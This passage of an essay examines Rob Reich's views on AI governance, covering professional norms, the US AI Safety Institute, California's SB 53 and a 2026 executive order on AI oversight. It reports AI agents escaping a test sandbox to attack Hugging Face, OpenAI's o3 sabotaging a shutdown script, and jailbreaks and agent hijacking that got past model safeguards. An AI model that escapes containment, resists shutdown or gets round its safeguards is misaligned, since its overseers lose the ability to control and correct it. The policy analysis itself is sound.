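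### The comparison with gene editing

Reich's favourite contrast is with biologists' response to CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. In his telling, its co-inventor Jennifer Doudna dreamed that Hitler wanted to use it, called her colleagues the next morning, and persuaded them to adopt a voluntary ban on editing human embryos. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the ban, other scientists ostracised him. This account is right in outline but wrong in several details.

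| Reich's account | What happened |
|---|---|
| Doudna had the nightmare a few months after the discovery, and the scientists published their statement six months after an emergency meeting. | Doudna and her colleagues published the discovery in June 2012. Scientists met in Napa, California, in January 2015 and published their statement in *Science* that March. |
| The scientists called for a ban on using CRISPR on human embryos or human beings. | They strongly discouraged any attempt to make babies with edited genes, but supported laboratory research. |
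| No conference would let He speak. | He spoke at an international summit in Hong Kong in November 2018, days after news of the edited babies broke. |
| China imprisoned He "for separate reasons". | In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years for illegal medical practice, in the same experiment. |

Reich holds biology up as a field that acted quickly, but almost three years passed between the discovery and the statement. In AI, several generations of models can reach the public in that time.

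Reich also misses how narrow the norm was. In April 2015, a month after the statement, a team in Guangzhou reported that it had edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The work was controversial, but other laboratories followed, and scientists did not expel those who did it. He Jiankui went further by implanting edited embryos, and twin girls were born. A rule against one recognisable act is much easier to enforce than a general duty to be responsible, and few acts in AI are so easy to recognise.

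Reich challenges audiences to name an AI developer who broke a norm but no law and suffered professionally for it. He Jiankui's case is also a poor match for this challenge, because a Shenzhen court found that he and two colleagues had practised medicine without a licence, violated national regulations and forged ethical review documents. Scientists had condemned He more than a year before the verdict, and the university had dismissed him by January 2019, so the norm did have force of its own, but it had not prevented the experiment. Several American scientists, some of them at Stanford, knew something of He's plans beforehand and raised no public alarm. The case is better evidence for Reich's view that norms and law depend on each other than for the idea that a profession can police itself.

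### Release norms and professional societies

Reich's most detailed proposal for a new norm concerns foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In 2022 some companies were publishing theirs in full while others shared only a research paper. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release*, a post that Reich wrote with them and the philosopher Kathleen Creel, argued that no company should decide this alone. Outside researchers need access to find a model's flaws, but wide access also makes misuse easier. The authors therefore broke the decision into what to release, to whom, when and how, and proposed a review board to work through requests from researchers:

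1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the access needed and a plan for managing risks.
3. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, review the proposal, and the board makes a recommendation.
4. The developer decides, and the public can see if it has departed from the board's advice.

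Liang and colleagues expected norms to grow out of a series of concrete decisions, much as judges build up case law. The last step is the weak point because the only penalty for ignoring the board is embarrassment. Voluntary restraint sometimes worked in those years. Lawfare describes how Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, reproduced OpenAI's unreleased GPT-2 model, then held it back to help establish responsible norms. But *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which cites the Stanford proposal, reported that the field still had no standards body for such decisions. That same month, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers needed to run it, and within about a week someone had leaked them online. Liang and colleagues had suggested a safer option, in which researchers study the weights on computers the developer controls.

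By 2025 Reich was looking to existing institutions. NeurIPS and ICML are the leading machine-learning conferences, and AI researchers build their reputations by publishing there. At FAR.AI he advised his listeners to seek election to the boards and change what the conferences reward. He did not want government to direct the conferences. The conferences can change researchers' habits, as NeurIPS showed when it began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the broader impact of their work and later added an ethics review.

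Reich told the same audience that fewer than 10 per cent of NeurIPS papers in 2023 and 2024 mentioned safety or security in their abstracts, and that the overwhelming majority concerned more capable AI. The figure does not come from a published count. A search for those two words would miss safety papers that use terms such as "alignment" or "robustness," and many of the remaining papers are about theory or uses in science. However, a broader estimate by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University also found that safety was a small share of AI research, about 2 per cent of work published between 2017 and 2022.

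### Competition and the place of universities

AI developers can work without a licence, unlike doctors and lawyers, whose professions can revoke theirs. Many of the most skilled developers work for competing companies. A company that delays a model for an extra month of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. Liang and colleagues recognised this as a collective action problem and hoped that more collaboration and transparency would ease it.

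An audience member at FAR.AI told Reich that no professional body has any power over someone who builds a billion-dollar AI startup with no regard for safety, and that two separate sets of norms may develop if democracies exclude China. Reich did not address the point about startups. On China, he said that scientists should keep talking outside government and put science ahead of geopolitics, though he admitted that he had nothing "particularly novel" to add.

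His other work suggests two replies. One is that researchers should carry a norm from job to job, so that a company with a bad reputation would struggle to hire. The other is that the AI industry needs an ethical code for its own survival, a view Parr attributes to Reich in *An A.I. Code of Ethics*. Neither reply is strong on its own. A company may agree that the industry would benefit from a code but prefer that only its rivals follow it. Researchers can also earn enough to tolerate a conference's disapproval. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* cites reports that Meta offered some researchers signing packages of around $100 million.

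Reich had already argued in 2021 for changing where the experts work. His reply to Acemoglu, "The Frontier of AI Science Should Be in Universities," appeared in *Redesigning AI*, a *Boston Review* forum on steering the technology towards better ends. According to Stanford HAI's summary, he objected to leaving critical questions to scientists who answer to corporate leaders. Tenured academics can publish unwelcome findings without risking their jobs, so they are better placed to uphold a norm that costs a company money.

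Since then, AI research has moved further towards industry. Chesterman and Loy (2026) find that its centre has shifted decisively to private laboratories, which have privileged access to data, computing power and engineers. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, published on Schneier on Security, cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Reich hopes that public-interest jobs will gain prestige among technical people, as they have among lawyers, who compete for poorly paid posts at the Department of Justice. Prestige might keep some researchers in universities, but they would still lack the computing power to train a frontier AI model.

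Universities can still examine models that companies have built. This costs much less than building them but requires the companies' permission, which a developer could always refuse under the 2022 proposal. Professional norms might make refusal embarrassing, but only a law could prohibit it.

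## Advising government at the US AI Safety Institute and in California

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), where Reich worked from April 2024 to January 2025, needed a company's permission to test its model before release. California, which he now advises, has made some safety duties compulsory.

### A philosopher on loan

AISI grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards. In April 2024 the Commerce Secretary added five people to its leadership. According to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, would design and run tests of advanced models, and Reich would bring in civil society (nonprofits, universities, professional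 associations and interest groups).

AISI already had a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society organisations. But Reich argued in Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024) that most technical experts on advanced AI work for the companies that build it, so an institute that listened only to experts would hear mainly from industry. He also suggested that AI might be the first frontier technology in US history to develop entirely outside the government's purview. Officials did know much less about AI models than the companies did, but his suggestion is too strong, since the telephone and the aeroplane also began with private money.

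Congress never authorised AISI or gave it a budget. In his FAR.AI talk of March 2025, Reich said that it ran on "couch change" left over in the department's accounts, and he recalled a staff retreat of 20 to 25 people. He joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, since Stanford paid his salary while he spent his sabbatical in federal service. American law lets universities and foundations pay for people to work full-time in government, an arrangement he called "rather strange." It is in tension with his argument in *Just Giving*, because it lets a wealthy private institution help decide which public offices have enough staff. Unlike a foundation's officers, though, Reich answered to an elected administration while he held the post.

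He left on 17 January 2025, the last working day before Donald Trump's inauguration. He had seriously considered staying, but he was unsure what would happen to AISI and wanted to use the rest of his sabbatical for other projects.

### Testing by consent

The White House negotiated voluntary safety commitments with leading AI companies in 2023. In Reich's account, the companies promised the government access to new models before release. The published commitments were looser and committed the companies only to internal and external testing, partly by independent experts. AISI gained firmer access in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it covering how its staff would access models and who would see the results. The staff then tested mainly for dangers to national security, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for a model's ability to copy itself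 without human help.

AISI and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way before Anthropic released it in October 2024. Publicly known tricks got round the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, much as they did with other companies' models. The institutes published these findings in November, weeks after the release. AISI could inform a company's decision about whether to release a model, but had no power to make that decision itself.

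Reich thinks the companies agreed easily because testing served their interests. They knew what their models could do and how fast the models were improving. With government testers involved, a company could say, in his words, "we are not grading our own homework," and if its model later contributed to a disaster, it could point to the tests in its defence. As far as he knew, no company had withdrawn by the time he left. Self-interest is a good explanation of why voluntary testing began, but it gives less reason to expect testing to last under pressure. A company may gain more by skipping the tests if it suspects its new model is dangerous and a rival is a few weeks behind.

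Reich also worried that the public would assume a model was safe because AISI had tested it. He and his colleagues repeatedly said that AISI was "not a safety certification agency." It examined a few specific risks, so a model that passed could still give bad medical advice or discriminate against job applicants. Taking part helped the companies reassure the public, so they had little reason to correct anyone who read too much into the results.

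AISI was not a regulator either, but Reich hoped to use it as a "bully pulpit" for the professional norms he found lacking in AI. Its other tasks were to improve the science of testing and to spread good practice. For instance, it could bring company experts together to agree on what a proper red-teaming exercise involves, without ordering anyone to perform one.

### Public science, geopolitics and China

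Reich argues that a democracy needs some public bodies devoted to science and partly insulated from party politics and international rivalry. He compared AISI with the Federal Reserve, which answers to elected politicians in important ways but sets interest rates by its own expert judgment. But the Federal Reserve's governors have 14-year terms set by statute, and its budget does not depend on Congress. AISI had neither protection, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office.

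AISI faced the question of insulation in practice when it helped to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network had ten initial members, including the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Reich described two ways to design such a network. One would bring together allies committed to democracy and human rights, which would exclude China. The other would focus on open science and on dangers that every country wants to avoid, such as engineered pathogens, and would admit any government willing to take part. He saw good arguments for both and mentioned a third option of leaving the matter deliberately vague and deciding later.

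His preference for science over geopolitics seems to favour the open network, though he did not say so outright. The case against the open network is strongest for the risks that AISI studied most, because anyone who runs a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon also learns which questions to ask. Governments would risk much less by sharing with a rival their methods for measuring reliability.

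### National security and the politics of catastrophe

Reich gave a political explanation for AISI's focus on weapons and cyberattacks. In the mid-2010s, he said, people worried about AI, many of them effective altruists, talked about human extinction and made no progress with officials. They later spoke of "catastrophic risk" instead, and someone built a demonstration of how AI might help with a biological weapon. National security officials who would have ignored a thought experiment about paperclips paid attention to the demonstration. Reich thought the change had worked, but he could not name anyone who had planned it and said he was describing it, not endorsing it.

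The focus on security also had drawbacks. One listener suggested that it might serve users' privacy badly. In 2024 Reich had told Stanford Impact Labs that model testing should ask whether a model amplifies bias and discrimination, and whether it can help build a weapon of mass destruction. A year later he described AISI's tests as mainly about national security and called that narrow focus helpful, because a Republican administration would care about it too. But many of the groups he had been hired to bring in know far more about discrimination than about pathogens, so although the narrow focus protected AISI, it probably left them with less to contribute.

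Reich considers it "a feature, not a bug" of democracy that law lags behind invention, and he does not think governments should regulate a technology as soon as it appears. Policy then tends to change either in small steps over many years or suddenly, after a disaster. "It's perverse to wish for a catastrophe," he said, "but nevertheless, we await one." He therefore urged AI safety researchers to draft far-reaching laws for several kinds of disaster in advance, which he thought too few people were doing.

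The responses in his two historical examples turned out differently. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and officials had wanted some of its powers for years. The National Security Agency later relied on one section of it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, as Edward Snowden revealed. Frightened legislators can turn a ready-made proposal into a bad law. His other example is the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. After the press exposed it in 1972, Congress took two years to pass a law on research with human subjects, and a national commission spent several more years working out ethical principles, but this slower response has lasted better. Drafting AI laws early would help most if critics had time to attack the drafts before anyone needed them.

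### What became of AISI

In March 2025 Reich said he had his "fingers crossed" that AISI would continue much as before. Most of its staff were still there, and he feared careless cuts to the federal workforce more than a deliberate decision to close it. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety."

The technical work survived. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American ones. Hijacking means slipping an AI agent instructions that its user never gave, and jailbreaking means getting round a model's safeguards. The findings are useful to anyone choosing a model, but the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance in AI.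 Reich had wanted the science to be insulated from geopolitics.

CAISI's authority in 2026 remained much like AISI's. That June, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology commented on a proposal to make CAISI's tests compulsory before a model's release. Under the proposal, CAISI still could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute pointed out that the requirement would therefore have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The organisation outlived the change of administration, as Reich had hoped, but people were still trying to give it the money and legal footing that it lacked when he was there.

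### California's disclosure law

California has gone further by passing a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer (revenue above $500 million) |
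|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic report | Fuller report, including risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped control, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers have only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to LexBlog. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for the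 largest companies.

The law requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, as a California State Assembly analysis put it, but does not set how safe a model must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, while waiting for certainty would leave the public exposed. Companies therefore design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. So far the companies' role is better developed than the government's, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its means of evaluating models.

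Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a paper for workshops held by the California Department of Technology. Stanford HAI published the paper on 25 September 2026 and describes it as giving the department "concrete recommendations" on implementing the law's transparency requirements.

By 1 January 2027 the department must also advise the legislature on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10^26, and the law would cover it. Operations used in later fine-tuning also count toward the limit.

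The threshold's main advantage is that a company can work out whether the law will apply before it starts training. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a forecast that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by the start of 2027. But because it measures the computing power used in training rather than the danger a model poses, the law could miss some risky models. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that better methods might produce more capable and riskier models below the threshold. DeepSeek's latest models at the time already fell below it, despite the weaknesses that CAISI had found in them.

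The California Department of Technology must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. That may be difficult, since in 2025 the Carnegie Endowment relied on outside analysts' estimates to count the models above the threshold. A threshold based on what models can do would track risk more closely, but a developer might not know until late in training whether its model had crossed it. Someone would also have to run reliable tests, which is the problem AISI was set up to solve.

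Reich describes states as "laboratories of democracy," an old phrase meaning that one state can try a policy before others risk it. The idea resembles his case for foundations, except that voters can remove the people running the experiment. By October 2026 New York and Illinois had joined California in enacting frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Because the three laws are similar, they test a limited range of policies, though they may show which details work.

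### The 2026 executive order

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reich told Pinney that building a sandbox no agent could escape would be only a "band-aid." He preferred to speed up the science of measuring AI and give policymakers better tools for understanding it. "We're no longer in the realm of the hypothetical," he said. His approach is sensible over several years, but stronger containment could protect other companies while that science develops, and a state could demand both.

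On 18 September, amid alarm over such incidents, Governor Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). That bill would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. The order told a state agency to speed up work on recent AI laws and called for experts to help with further recommendations, but it did not impose a shutoff. The sequence fits Reich's account of policy change, in which an unused proposal returns after a shock, although this shock fell well short of a catastrophe.

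The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers on 23 September:

- Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer and an early product leader at Google and Twitter
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy
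- Rob Reich

Reich's role is advisory, as at AISI. He said he hoped to speed up the science of AI testing and set up "robust frameworks of independent assessment and oversight."

### Verifiers inside the companies

One proposal before the group would require frontier AI companies to let independent verifiers work inside them, checking whether each company follows its published safety framework and making their own assessment of its safety tests. For example, if a company's framework commits it to extra security once a model can find serious software flaws, a verifier could examine the test results, judge whether the testers had tried hard enough, and confirm that the security was in place. Under SB 53 alone, the public gets only the company's description.

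Verifiers working inside a company could also see problems that AISI's pre-release tests might miss. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment, so a check at product launch might have come too late.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms. But accountants check a company's books against accepted standards, and Reich has complained for years that AI testing has few such standards. Auditors can also lose their independence, as Arthur Andersen did when it approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Verifiers would be in a similar position if an AI company chose them, paid them and could dismiss them. California could instead follow the model of large American banks, where government examiners work on site, but it would have to find and pay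 people with rare skills.

Those people also change jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI. Neither move suggests that anything was wrong with their work. But a verifier who hopes to work for the company being checked has a reason to be lenient, so California may need rules on how soon verifiers can take jobs at companies they have checked.

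### An emergency shutoff

The group is also considering whether companies should have to develop an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch," for frontier models. Kay (2026) reported in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* that this might not be technically feasible. Feasibility depends largely on what the switch has to do. A company can cut off customers' access to a model on its own servers and stop the machines that run it, but it cannot recall a copy that someone has stolen or downloaded, as Meta found when its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023. The vetoed bill dealt with this by covering only copies under a developer's control.

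Agents make the task harder because one that has broken into another company's network may leave programs running there after the original model stops. Models may also interfere with the switch. In tests published by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to turn it off, even when told to allow the shutdown. A switch would therefore need to work outside the model's reach, and engineers would have to test it regularly. Experts at UCLA thought the wider order could be effective, according to the Daily Bruin's *Gavin Newsom's executive order increases AI oversight, proposes 'kill switch'* (2026). Even a partial shutoff could limit the damage from a model that is still on its developer's machines.

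Someone would also have to decide when to use it. Shutting down a widely used model could interrupt work at hospitals and banks, so a false alarm would do harm. In *System Error*, Reich and his co-authors wanted democratic institutions, rather than company executives, to settle such conflicts. In an emergency there may be only minutes to decide, so legislators would have to set the conditions for a shutdown in advance and say who may order one.
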